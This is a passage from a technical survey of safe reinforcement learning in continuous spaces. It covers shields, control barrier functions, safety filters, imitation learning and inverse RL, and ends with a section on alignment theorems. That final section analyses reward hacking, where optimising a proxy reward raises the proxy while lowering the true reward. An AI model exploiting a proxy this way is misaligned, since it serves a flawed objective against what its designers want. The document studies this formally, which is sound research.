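Suppose p = 0.3 and the robot holds at the edge. It falls with probability 0.2, and a fallen robot has level 1, so its new level q′ at the edge must satisfy 0.2 + 0.8q′ ≤ 0.3. The new level can therefore be at most 0.125, which is too low for the robot to hold again with certainty. It may still hold with probability 0.625 and otherwise step right, which brings its total risk to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.3. After that, it must avoid all risk. SOOPER's switching rule does not update a risk level in this way.

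The way Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute β ensures that the agent always has an allowed action. In every safe state, some action satisfies Σ p(s′|s,a) β(s′) ≤ β(s). Since q is at least β(s), the agent can always take that action and give each next state the level β(s′). The average level never rises during a run and every unsafe state has level 1, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays within the limit p. Ordinary value iteration is unsuitable for computing β because it starts from zero and approaches m from below, and a bound that is too low would require a level of safety the agent cannot achieve.

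### Shields without a table

A continuous MDP has infinitely many state-action pairs, so they cannot be checked one by one. The allowed actions in a state form a region, which may be empty, and finding a good replacement in it for a disallowed action is an optimisation problem.

One option is to compute the shield on a grid. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) look for the largest set of safe cells in which each cell has an action that takes all its points into another cell of the set. (The table of an interval MDP can serve the same purpose with probabilities.) Such a shield is sound, but the set can be empty even when the system is safe. In their example, a point circles the origin, where there is a disc-shaped obstacle, and never hits the disc if it starts outside it. But on a grid of 16 square cells, every cell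 that touches the disc counts as unsafe, and so does every cell containing a point that moves into an unsafe cell. Applying this rule repeatedly leaves no safe cells.

Brorholt and colleagues solve this by changing coordinates. If the grid divides angle and radius instead of x and y, the cell boundaries follow the motion, and the cells away from the disc stay safe. In their case studies, such transformations shrank the grid by several orders of magnitude. The engineer has to find a suitable transformation, which is easiest when the system conserves some quantity, like the radius here.

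Another option is to learn the table's contents. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) trains a critic, a neural network that estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. If the agent's proposed mixture of actions would exceed its remaining cost budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to stay within it. This still permits the coin-flipping policy from the discussion of cost budgets, whereas a classical shield would forbid the costly action altogether.

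PROSH needs no model of the environment, but it limits only the expected cost. Its bound depends on the critic's largest error over all states and actions, and tests alone cannot establish that error in a continuous space, as with learned dynamics.

### The exact rule for the point robot

Without noise, the point robot moves to x′ = x + a, so the exact safety rule is a ≥ −x. The safe action nearest to a proposed action a is max(a, −x). At x = 0.5, the shield changes a = −0.8 to −0.5, which moves the robot to x′ = 0, the edge of the safe region and still inside it. Standing still is always allowed, so there is always a safe action available.

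Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same robot to illustrate how to write a safety requirement in logic. Their rule, "if x < 1, forbid a < −1", is mistaken because it allows a = −0.8 at x = 0.5, which takes the robot to −0.3, in the drop. They call the example highly simplified, but it shows that a shield can always enforce its rule and still let the robot fall. If the robot's steps are at most 1 long, the rule forbids nothing. The rule "if x < 1, forbid a < 0" would then be safe, though it would also block harmless moves such as a = −0.5 at x = 0.9.

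When a robot has momentum, even an exact one-step rule is inadequate. Suppose the robot can change its velocity v by at most 1 per step and then moves by the new velocity. At x = 2.5 with v = −3, braking as hard as possible takes it to x = 0.5, which is safe. In the next step it can only slow to v = −1, so it ends at x = −0.5, which is unsafe. A shield that checks only one step ahead would therefore allow the first move, even though it leads to a state with no safe action.

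The shield therefore has to keep the robot in a controlled invariant set, which is a set of safe states where every state has at least one action that is certain to keep the robot in the set. For this robot, the distance to the edge must be at least the braking distance, which is 3 metres at v = −3.

### Proving in advance that a safe action exists

Kim and colleagues call a shield realizable if, for every observation and all possible contents of the shield's memory, at least one action meets all the requirements. They check this before deployment by treating the observation and memory contents as an opponent's move and determining whether every such move has a valid action as a reply.

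Kim and colleagues write the requirements in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "always" and "in the next step", extended with arithmetic on real numbers. If formulas may refer to earlier values of a variable, realizability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm settles every case, because such references can reach back without limit. Kim and colleagues avoid these references by assuming that the safety-relevant dynamics are known and deterministic. A formula can then express the next position as x + a, computed now, instead of relating it to earlier values. They call the resulting class of formulas the anticipation fragment and prove that realizability is decidable for it. For a one-step rule made of polynomial inequalities, the check projects the allowed state-action pairs onto the states. As noted in the discussion of measurability, this projection can also be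 described by polynomial inequalities, so an algorithm can test whether it covers every state.

Kim and colleagues' main experiment simulates a robot that must reach a target among unknown obstacles. The robot has 23 distance sensors and two continuous actions, driving and turning. It has no momentum, so looking one step ahead is enough. The shield forbids turning towards an obstacle that is too close and limits each move to the free distance that the sensors measure. With these requirements alone, the robot often moved back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out, so the shield also forbids repeating a recent action in the same place.

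The ban on repetition can leave a robot with no allowed action, because it may already have tried them all. In one configuration, this happened in 336 of 500 test episodes. In another, it happened in none of 500 episodes, although the offline check showed that it was possible.

During training, the agent without a shield reached a 98.1% success rate but collided in 1.2% of runs. Kim and colleagues then tested five agents in 500 runs each. The last agent in the table is Expert A without access to its distance sensors, though the shield could still use them.

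| Agent | Collisions, no shield | Collisions, full shield | Success, no shield | Success, full shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 3% | 0% | 87% | 92% |
| Expert B | 3% | 0% | 88% | 90% |
| Moderate A | 1% | 0% | 77% | 80% |
| Moderate B | 4% | 0% | 85% | 87% |
| Expert A without sensors | 78% | 1% | 22% | 69% |

For comparison, agents trained with a Lagrange multiplier and no shield collided in 5% to 9% of runs. The remaining 1% in the last row comes from obstacles the sensors missed. The proof of realizability shows that some action always meets the written requirements, but not that the requirements prevent every collision. The zeros are also uncertain, since an agent that collides in 0.6% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 500 runs without a collision.

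When the agent proposes a forbidden action, an optimiser searches for the allowed action with the closest turning rate. If the optimiser runs out of time, a solver supplies any allowed action. Choosing the closest action matters most for bad policies, and raised the success rate of the agent without sensors from 47% to 69%. Kim and colleagues report that their method does not run in real time, the only property in their comparison that it lacks. This is a serious limitation for a robot that needs dozens of commands per second.

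### Safety layers and control barrier functions

Correcting an action is much faster if the safety rule is linear in the action. In 2018, Gal Dalal and colleagues proposed a safety layer, which is a final step that projects a policy network's output onto the allowed actions. Let c(s) be a safety measurement that must stay at or below C. From recorded transitions, a second network learns a vector b(s) such that the next measurement is approximately c(s) + b(s)·a. The layer then chooses the action closest to the proposal a₀ for which this prediction is at most C. With a single constraint, the solution is

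a = a₀ − max{ 0, (c(s) + b(s)·a₀ − C) / |b(s)|² } b(s).

For the point robot, c = −x, C = 0 and b = −1. At x = 0.5 with a₀ = −0.8, the fraction is 0.3 and the corrected action is −0.5, the same as under the exact rule. In general the linear prediction has errors, and the corrected action may exceed what the motors can deliver. The layer also predicts only one step ahead, so by itself it doesn't protect a robot with momentum.

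A control barrier function provides the missing foresight. It is a function h that is nonnegative on a controlled invariant set and negative outside it. For a system that moves in continuous time according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition on u as

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

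where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The first term is the rate at which h changes. Well inside the set, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks towards the boundary, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. Since the condition is linear in u, finding the nearest permitted action is a small convex problem.

In discrete time, the analogous condition is h(x′) ≥ (1−κ)h(x), where 0 < κ ≤ 1. With h(x) = x, the noise-free point robot must choose a ≥ −κx. Setting κ = 1 gives the exact rule, and a smaller κ makes the robot slow down as it approaches the edge.

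The difficulty is finding h. A robot in continuous time might control its acceleration u, between −1 and 1. The choice h = x fails because its rate of change is the velocity v, which u cannot change instantly. The braking distance is v²/2, so h = x − v²/2 works while the robot is moving towards the edge. At x = 3 and v = −2, for example, h = 1. With α(h) = h, the condition becomes −2(1−u) + 1 ≥ 0, so the robot must brake with u ≥ ½. Full braking satisfies the condition whenever h ≥ 0. Machines with many joints usually have no such simple formula.

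### Why unbounded noise rules out certainty

If the point robot's noise never exceeds 0.1, the safe rule is a ≥ 0.1 − x. With Gaussian noise, which can carry the robot any distance, there is no safe rule and no controlled invariant set on the safe side of the edge.

The chance of a violation may be tiny at each step, but it accumulates. Suppose a robot must stay in a corridor between 0 and 2 metres, can aim for any position at each step, and has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres. Its safest choice is always to aim for the middle, which leaves a 0.00006 probability of leaving the corridor at each step. It then has a 53% chance of still being inside after 10,000 steps and a 0.2% chance after 100,000. No shield can improve on these figures. A robot with unlimited room could keep its total risk small by retreating further at every step, but it could never reduce the risk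 to zero.

### Optimality under a filter

One might expect a shield to make the learned policy worse, since it interferes with exploration. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a sufficiently permissive one costs nothing in the long run. They call a filter φ perfect if it satisfies two conditions:

- φ(s,a) always keeps the system in the largest controlled invariant set of safe states.
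- If a already does so, φ(s,a) = a.

The agent trains in a filtered MDP, in which the environment replaces each action a in state s with φ(s,a) and gives the reward for φ(s,a). Oh and colleagues show that a policy within ε of optimal in this MDP, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy. The proof compares the Bellman update for the best safe policy, which maximises over safe actions only, with the update for the filtered MDP, which maximises over all actions. In the filtered MDP the outcome depends on a only through φ(s,a), and the possible values of φ(s,a) are exactly the safe actions in s. The two maxima are therefore equal, and so are the optimal values.

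The theorem assumes bounded rewards, dynamics that don't change over time, a measurable filter, and a starting state inside the largest invariant set, which must be nonempty and closed. It therefore doesn't cover the robot in the corridor, whose largest invariant set is empty.

A filter that is safe but too strict can lower the best achievable return. For example, suppose the noise-free point robot starts at x = 1 and earns 1 − x per step, with γ = 0.9. Under the exact rule, it moves straight to the edge and earns a discounted return of 9. Under the rule a ≥ −x/2, it can at most halve its distance to the edge at each step, and it earns about 8.2.

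Oh and colleagues also show that a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs converges on the filtered MDP, provided its exploration conditions still hold. This result doesn't establish how fast the algorithm learns. At x = 0.5, every proposal below −0.5 has the same effect, so a gradient method learns nothing from small changes to such a proposal.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one task the car drives to a goal among pillars, and in the other it follows a circle inside a square wall. Computing the largest invariant set by dynamic programming is impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and the car has 40 or 72 observations. They therefore trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates how safe each state is. One filter relied on the network's estimate. The other simulated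 the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car came safely to a stop.

The simulation-based filter had no violations in five training runs per task. The network-based filter had some, but fewer than either baseline: constrained policy optimisation, which limits expected cost, and a standard learner whose episodes ended after a violation. Both filters matched or exceeded the baselines' final rewards.

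These results agree with the theorem but aren't direct instances of it. The simulation-based filter rejects any state from which its fallback policy fails to stop, even if a better policy would succeed, so the filter isn't necessarily perfect. It also makes its predictions with a perfect copy of the environment, which no real car has. The count of zero covers only the training of the task policy, which took at most 150,000 steps. The fallback policy had already trained for two million steps in the simulator.

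### Larger systems and unknown dynamics

Yun and colleagues avoid computing an invariant set explicitly. For a quadrotor, their method works as follows.

1. The engineer certifies a small set of states around a steady flight condition, along with a simple controller that keeps the quadrotor there.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a backup policy to reach this set quickly without leaving the safe region.
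3. At each step of operation, the computer simulates the backup policy from the current state.
4. A projection layer replaces the task policy's action by the nearest one that satisfies a barrier condition at a series of points along the simulated run.

The invariant set consists of the states from which the backup policy succeeds within a fixed time. In these states, the backup policy's own action always satisfies the conditions, so the layer always has a solution. A poor backup policy makes the set smaller but not unsafe, so nobody has to verify the network that computes the policy.

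The quadrotor had ten state variables and had to follow a vertical loop without crossing a ceiling set below the top of the loop. It stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 test episodes, with a typical position error of 0.59 metres. With a hand-designed backup policy it was just as safe, but the error was 1.34 metres. Constrained policy optimisation kept only 70% of episodes safe. When Yun and colleagues added the projection layer only after training, instead of training with it, every episode was still safe but tracking was 41% to 45% worse. A decision took 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics processor, which is fast enough for real-time control.

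This method requires known, noise-free dynamics. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, instead learn a safe set from data when the dynamics are random and unknown. From every state in the set, some policy must keep the system inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. In a linear MDP, the expected value of any function of the next state is linear in the known features, so a regression can estimate it. Hashimoto and colleagues subtract a margin for statistical error from these estimates as they work backwards over N steps. They discard states whose probability of staying inside is too low and repeat the calculation until the set stops shrinking. Certifying the final set requires a fresh dataset because the original data were used to construct it.

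| | Yun and colleagues | Hashimoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Known, without noise | Unknown, random, linear in known features |
| Actions | Continuous | A finite list |
| Safe set | States from which the backup policy recovers | Cells of a grid |
| Guarantee | Certain safety | Probability 1 − ε over N steps, with a stated confidence |
| Largest test | Quadrotor, 10 state variables | Car on a hill, 2 state variables |

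Hashimoto and colleagues tested their shield on a version of Mountain Car with three actions and a grid of 6,000 points. For both learning algorithms they tried, 9 of 30 training runs were free of violations without the shield, and all 30 were with it. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 for the other, probably because the car needs to build up speed near the limits to climb the hill.

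The theory does not explain this success. The car's motion is noise-free, so it is not a linear MDP for any finite number of features. For a continuous space, the proof also subtracts from a probability a margin for the grid, equal to the number of features times their Lipschitz constant times the grid spacing. With the experiment's 108 features, this margin is at least about 10, so a shield that applied it would allow no actions.

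Even a valid certificate of this kind can give a weak guarantee over a long run. Hashimoto and colleagues write out their shielding algorithm for N = 1, where ε is the risk of leaving the set at each step. With ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability of staying in the set for all 4,000 steps of a training run is only about 2%.

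## Learning from demonstrations with continuous actions

A robot can also learn by copying an expert, such as a human operator or a slow but careful planner. In behaviour cloning, an engineer records the expert's states and actions and trains a network to predict the action from the state. The robot needs no reward function, and it doesn't have to try dangerous actions to learn that they are dangerous.

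The network learns only from states the expert visited. A small mistake can take the robot somewhere the expert never went, where its next mistake is likely to be larger, a problem called compounding error.

### Finite actions

With finitely many actions, compounding error is bounded. Suppose the network disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that over T steps the robot's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. This is because the chance that a run contains any mistake is at most Tε, and a mistake adds at most T to the cost of the run. For T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the extra cost is at most 1, and doubling T raises this bound to 4.

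Dylan Foster and colleagues removed the dependence on T in some settings in 2024, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) note in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. Their method trains the policy with the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. If a run differs from the expert's with probability p, the extra cost is at most p times the largest possible total cost. More demonstrations reduce p, and the bound need not depend on T if the total cost has a fixed range and the policy doesn't have to learn something new for every step.

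### Why the finite bounds do not transfer

Both results require the network to reproduce the expert's actions exactly, with high probability. Their proofs measure closeness in total variation or the similar Hellinger distance, so a slightly wrong action counts as much as a very wrong one. If the expert sets the steering to 0.500 and the network sets it to 0.501, the two policies are at the maximum distance. Then ε = 1 and the bound on the extra cost is T², although no run can cost more than T.

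More data doesn't help a learner match a continuous action exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues consider an expert whose action is a 1-Lipschitz function of a state between 0 and 1. From n exact observations, a learner can get within about 1/n of the expert's action, but in the worst case it still has probability 1 of missing the exact value in a new state. If both policies included Gaussian noise, the distance between their action distributions would shrink as their actions got closer, as it did for grids, but a deterministic expert adds no noise.

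An engineer could instead round all actions to a finite list, which makes exact agreement possible. But Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can also compound exponentially. The size of the error is also a poor predictor of the harm it does. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value-Preserving Action Quantization* that the lost value depends on how well the listed actions reproduce the states the robot can reach, and they choose the list accordingly.

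A better bound takes into account how far the network's actions are from the expert's. If the expected future cost under the learned policy has Lipschitz constant L in the action, the extra cost is at most L times the training error, which is the typical distance between the network's and the expert's actions, summed over the run. This bound is useful for long runs only if L stays moderate as runs get longer. It does if the learned policy stabilises the system, but a learner cannot guarantee this when the dynamics are unknown.

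### Two systems with the same demonstrations

Simchowitz and colleagues show that imitation can fail even in systems that are exponentially stable both under the expert's control (closed loop) and under any fixed sequence of actions (open loop). Exponential stability means that a disturbance of size δ changes the state t steps later by at most Cρ^t δ, for some C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1, so its effect dies out over time.

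The core of the proof is a pair of systems with two state variables, x and y, and two actions, a and b. One choice of their parameter gives these numbers:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + a | −0.9x + 0.6y + a |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + b | 0.2y + b |
| Expert's a | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
| Expert's b | 0.6x | 0 |

In both systems, the expert brings x to zero in one step and shrinks y to a fifth of its value. All demonstrations in this part of the state space start at x = 0. From these states, the expert chooses a = −0.6y and b = 0 in both systems, and x stays at zero. The demonstrations are the same in both systems, so the learner cannot tell how the expert would correct a deviation in x.

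Close to the origin, a smooth imitator that copies the demonstrations must choose roughly a = kx − 0.6y for some number k. Each step then multiplies a deviation in x by 1.4 + k in System 1 and by k − 0.9 in System 2. The deviation shrinks in System 1 only if k is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in System 2 only if k is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no k works for both. The best compromise, k = −0.25, makes deviations grow by 15% per step in either system, so a one-millimetre error grows to more than a metre after 50 steps.

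The initial error comes from demonstrations in a separate region, where the right action is an unknown nonlinear function of the state. The network can only approximate this function, so it lands slightly off x = 0 where the expert would land exactly on it. If the function has k variables and s bounded derivatives, n demonstrations allow a training error of order εₙ = n^{−s/k}. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that every algorithm that returns "simple" policies has, on some system in the family, an extra cost over H steps of at least

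C₂ min{ 1.05^H εₙ, 1/(ML²) }.

A simple policy depends only on the current state, and any noise has the same distribution in every state. Its average action has Lipschitz constant L, and M limits how fast the slope of that average changes. The second term is needed because the learner can avoid the instability by not copying a = −0.6y, which has its own drawback.

Lengthening the task from 100 to 200 steps multiplies the bound by about 130, until the bound reaches that cap. With k = 4 and s = 2, the training error falls like 1/√n, so offsetting this increase would take about 17,000 times as many demonstrations. In the finite case, the bound T²ε would only quadruple.

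The theorem restricts the policy and not the training method, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning and any other method that uses only the demonstrations. It still applies if the learner knows the cost function.

### What escapes the bound

This construction fails if we drop any one of the requirements for a simple policy. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a single state variable x whose coefficient has an unknown sign. The next state is either 1.2x + a or −1.2x + a, so the right correction is −1.2x or 1.2x, respectively.

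- A policy with a clock can alternate between the two corrections. The wrong one multiplies x by 2.4, but the right one then brings it to zero. A policy with a memory can work out the sign from the first transition.
- A policy whose randomness depends on the state can choose between the two corrections by flipping a coin. Starting from x = 0.001, the average deviation never exceeds about 0.004 if one counts deviations above 1 as 1. Still, x goes beyond 1 in one run out of 256, so a small average error does not mean state-wise safety.
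- A policy that is not smooth can switch between the corrections in ever thinner shells around zero.

Random policies only partly avoid this problem. Simchowitz and colleagues study a broad class of random policies whose average action varies smoothly with the state, which includes most mixtures of Gaussians. For this class, they prove that the error on the original family either grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly with n than the training error. This result uses a measure of cost that gives more weight to rare large errors.

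Knowing the dynamics also helps, because the learner can then restrict itself to policies that stabilise them, although finding such a policy may take a lot of computation. Varied data helps too, but an expert who keeps the robot precisely on course provides the least variety. If the expert's states have a smooth, spread-out density at every step after the first, the error of ordinary behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to H, plus a small term for states near the edge of the data. This holds for smooth policies and a stabilising expert, even if the system is unstable on its own. In the two-system example, varied data would include states with x ≠ 0 and so reveal the right k.

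If the system may be unstable in open loop, then for any algorithm that learns only from demonstrations, the extra cost on some system is at least of order 2^H εₙ, up to a constant cap. This holds for every class of policy, including policies that are random, change abruptly or have memory. The proof requires H ≤ ½e^{d/8}, where d is the number of state variables, so it covers a 100-step task only if the system has at least 43 state variables. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that more complex policies could do better on unstable systems with few state variables.

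### An experiment in which doing nothing wins

Simchowitz and colleagues also ran common imitation methods on their stable construction. They measured the largest deviation in x, which the expert keeps at zero. The methods were:

- behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss;
- a diffusion policy, which generates each action by starting from random noise and removing it in stages with a network;
- a diffusion policy with action chunking, which predicts a sequence of 4 or 8 actions and carries out all of them before looking at the state again.

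Behavioral cloning with a squared-error loss had a large compounding error. Its deviation grew during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell, so an engineer who monitored only the held-out error would have picked a worse policy. The diffusion policy did better, and action chunking improved it further.

With no control or purely random control, deviations were larger at first but eventually smaller than under any learned policy. System 1 illustrates the reason. Without control, a positive x pushes y down, and a negative y then pulls x back, so a deviation of 1 rises to about 1.7 after three steps but is below 0.001 after fifty. The expert's action −0.6y cancels this pull, which is harmless because the expert also corrects x directly. An imitator that copies −0.6y cancels the pull too, but has not learned the direct correction needed to replace it.

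Simchowitz and colleagues designed the system to be hard to imitate, and the score doesn't measure whether the robot performs the rest of the expert's task, so the result doesn't mean that idle robots generally beat trained ones.

### Why chunks help

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the success of action chunking to stability. While executing a chunk, the robot doesn't react to its own deviations, so a system that is stable in open loop has time to damp them.

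A short calculation shows how long a chunk must be. Suppose the network plans each chunk as if a policy with Lipschitz constant L were controlling some stable simulated system. If two runs are δ apart at the start of a chunk, their i-th planned actions, counting from zero, differ by at most LCρ^i δ. Adding up the effects of these differences on the real system, the runs are at most

(Cρ^ℓ + C²L ℓ ρ^{ℓ−1}) δ

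apart after ℓ steps. For C = L = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the factor is 1.8 for single actions, 1.1 for chunks of 12 and 0.95 for chunks of 13. With 13 or more actions per chunk, deviations are therefore certain to shrink from one chunk to the next.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the action chunks are long enough, the total squared deviation from the expert's run is at most a constant times the training error, however long the task. The simulated system in the proof can differ considerably from the real one. But the network's chunks must be ones that a stable policy could produce on a stable system, and ordinary training does not enforce this.

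They tested the idea on a simulated robot arm hanging up a tool, with 100 demonstrations and full knowledge of the state. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly improved the success rate, while only predicting longer chunks made less difference. The policy commanded positions and a fast low-level controller tracked them, so the system the policy acted on was stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

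Chunking also delays the robot's reactions. At ten actions per second, a chunk of 13 actions lasts 1.3 seconds, during which the policy cannot respond to a person who steps into the robot's path. A shield that checks every action could still intervene.

### Showing the robot how to recover

Demonstrations for systems that are unstable on their own have to include recoveries from mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger, an algorithm in which the learned policy controls the robot and the expert says what they would have done in each state. The engineer adds these answers to the data, retrains the network and repeats the process.

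With finitely many actions, the extra cost is then about uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself visits and u is the most that one wrong action can raise the expert's remaining cost. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. If the action causes an irreversible fall, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

This bound also counts exact matches, but Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger can keep other losses, such as the squared error, small along the learner's own path, which is useful with continuous actions. Suppose the expert's closed loop is exponentially stable with C = 1 and ρ = 0.8, and the network stays within 0.01 of the expert's action in every state the robot visits. The robot then stays within 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05 of the expert's path. A small average error would not guarantee this at every step. DAgger's drawback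 is that the partly trained policy makes its mistakes on the real robot.

Zhang and colleagues leave the expert in control and add random noise to its actions in some of the demonstrations. They record the action the expert intended, not the noisy one the robot carried out. In the two-system example, noise in a moves x away from zero, so the next recorded action shows whether the expert corrects with −1.4x or 0.9x. If half the demonstrations are noisy, the policies and dynamics are smooth, and the noise level σ is not too large, the total squared deviation is at most of order T/σ² times the training error. The lower bound for unstable systems doesn't apply because the data no longer come from the undisturbed expert.

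In simulation, this method performed about as well as DAgger on HalfCheetah, although it collects all its data in one go. Training on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic at high noise levels. On hardware, the expert needs enough room to recover from each disturbance. It may not have that room beside a drop, and the edge also violates the smoothness assumption.

### Inferring the reward

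Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. A robot can then optimise this reward, even in states where it has no demonstrations. The reward function is never unique. For example, if every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, including the expert's.

In a finite MDP with a known transition kernel, a reward function is consistent with the expert's behavior if the expert's action in each state is at least as good as every alternative. This condition gives finitely many linear inequalities in the rewards, one for each state and alternative action. With a continuous state space, there are infinitely many.

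Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, reduce them to a finite number. Their basic setting has one state variable between −1 and 1, finitely many actions and a known expert policy. The transition kernel is unknown, but the learner can try any action in any state. They use an orthonormal basis, which is a list of functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as sines and cosines of increasing frequency. This basis lets the learner estimate each coefficient separately by averaging.

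1. Write the density of the next state as p(s′|s,a) = Σ φᵢ(s′) Zᵢⱼ φⱼ(s), and estimate the first k × k coefficients from random transitions.
2. Write the reward as Σ αᵢ φᵢ(s). The advantage of the expert's action over any other action is then linear in the numbers αᵢ.
3. Use a linear program to find the αᵢ with the smallest sum of absolute values for which this advantage is at least 1 at every point of a grid. A Lipschitz bound covers the states in between.

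If k × k coefficients describe the kernel well enough, the method finds a correct reward with probability at least 1 − δ from on the order of k² ln(k/δ) samples. This expression omits factors that can be very large. For γ = 0.9, k = 10, δ = 0.05 and a margin β of 1, the stated bounds require about 4 billion samples per action, even with an arbitrarily fine grid and the mildest error growth. The margin is the smallest advantage of the expert's action in any state, for a reward whose coefficients' absolute values sum to 1.

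The need for a positive margin is a more serious limitation. Dexter and colleagues assume for simplicity that the expert takes action 1 in every state, which one can always arrange in a finite MDP by renaming the actions in each state. But suppose that in a continuous MDP the expert steers left on one side of a post and right on the other. If the density of the next state varies continuously with the current state, so does the difference in value between the two actions. That difference must be zero where the expert switches, so there is no positive margin. With such dynamics, the guarantee covers only experts who take the same action everywhere.

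Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, study the set of all rewards that make the expert optimal. They prove that learning this set in an MDP with S states can take at least on the order of S queries to the expert, even if the MDP is linear and the learner can query a deterministic expert in any state. The expert's action in one more state can always rule out further rewards, so no finite number of queries is enough when there are infinitely many states. If the learner knows the expert's policy in advance, the number of episodes it needs no longer depends on S. In a linear MDP, restricting the rewards to combinations of the known features can leave only the zero reward.

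Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a degree of compatibility, which depends on how far the expert's return under a given reward falls short of the best possible return. An engineer might accept every reward for which the shortfall is at most 0.1. Because the shortfall is an average over runs, states that the expert seldom visits hardly affect it. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, can classify rewards this way in a linear MDP without knowing the expert's policy in advance, and the number of episodes it needs doesn't depend on the number of states. But even the point robot with Gaussian noise is not a linear MDP, so this result, like the regret bounds, doesn't cover it.

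A reward compatible with the demonstrations can still omit what the expert cares about most. Suppose an expert always steers the point robot away from the drop towards a goal on the right. This behaviour fits a reward for reaching the goal, with or without a large penalty for falling. On new terrain, where the quickest route runs along an edge, a robot that optimises the reward without the penalty may take that route despite a risk of falling that the expert would not have accepted.

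## Alignment theorems proved for finite MDPs

A reward written by hand or inferred from demonstrations is only a proxy for what the designer wants. Several theorems in alignment research describe what can go wrong when an agent optimises a proxy, plans with a flawed model of its environment, or has goals that nobody knows in advance. All of them assume finitely many states, actions or outcomes. In continuous spaces, some still hold but need a different proof, one is false, and some cannot be stated without a new definition.

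### Reward hacking

Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected discounted returns of a policy π under two rewards, such as the true reward and a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the two rewards hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of rewards is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy in the set the same value, or if the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank the policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues ask whether any other pairs are unhackable.

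In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room completely or leave it alone. A plan with a higher proxy reward than another cleans at least one more of those two rooms, and the other plan can make up at most one room by cleaning the kitchen, so its true reward is never higher. If the robot can also clean half a room, the proxy gives ½ for cleaning half the attic and 0 for cleaning the kitchen, while the true reward gives ½ and 1. Cleaning the attic with probability ½ has the same effect, so either continuous actions or randomisation can make this pair hackable.

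Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. On any policy set that contains an open set, two non-trivial unhackable rewards must be equivalent. (An open set contains, along with each of its policies, every policy with slightly different action probabilities.) The theorem covers the set of all stationary policies and the set of all policies within ε of optimal. The proof has three steps:

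1. List how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with discounting. These visit counts are the occupancy measure divided by 1−γ, and they form a vector in R^{|S||A|}. A policy's value is the dot product of this vector with the reward.
2. Because of the conservation laws, the vectors lie in a flat subspace with |S|(|A|−1) dimensions, as many as it takes to describe a policy. For the three-cell robot, that is six. A theorem called invariance of domain then implies that an open set of policies has an open set of visit counts.
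3. Through any point of this open set, each reward has a flat surface of points with equal value. If the two surfaces differ, some nearby point is better under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair is hackable. If they coincide everywhere, linearity makes the two rankings the same.

The second step uses finiteness, because invariance of domain fails in infinitely many dimensions. For example, the map from (x₁, x₂, …) to (0, x₁, x₂, …) is continuous and one-to-one, but its image contains no nonempty open set, because any change to the first entry leaves the image. The theorem's condition that a set of policies be open can also fail. If the actions form an interval and policies choose them with probability densities, a tiny change on a small set of actions can make any density negative somewhere. Under the usual integrated distance, no nonempty set of policies is then open, so the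 theorem is vacuous if taken literally.

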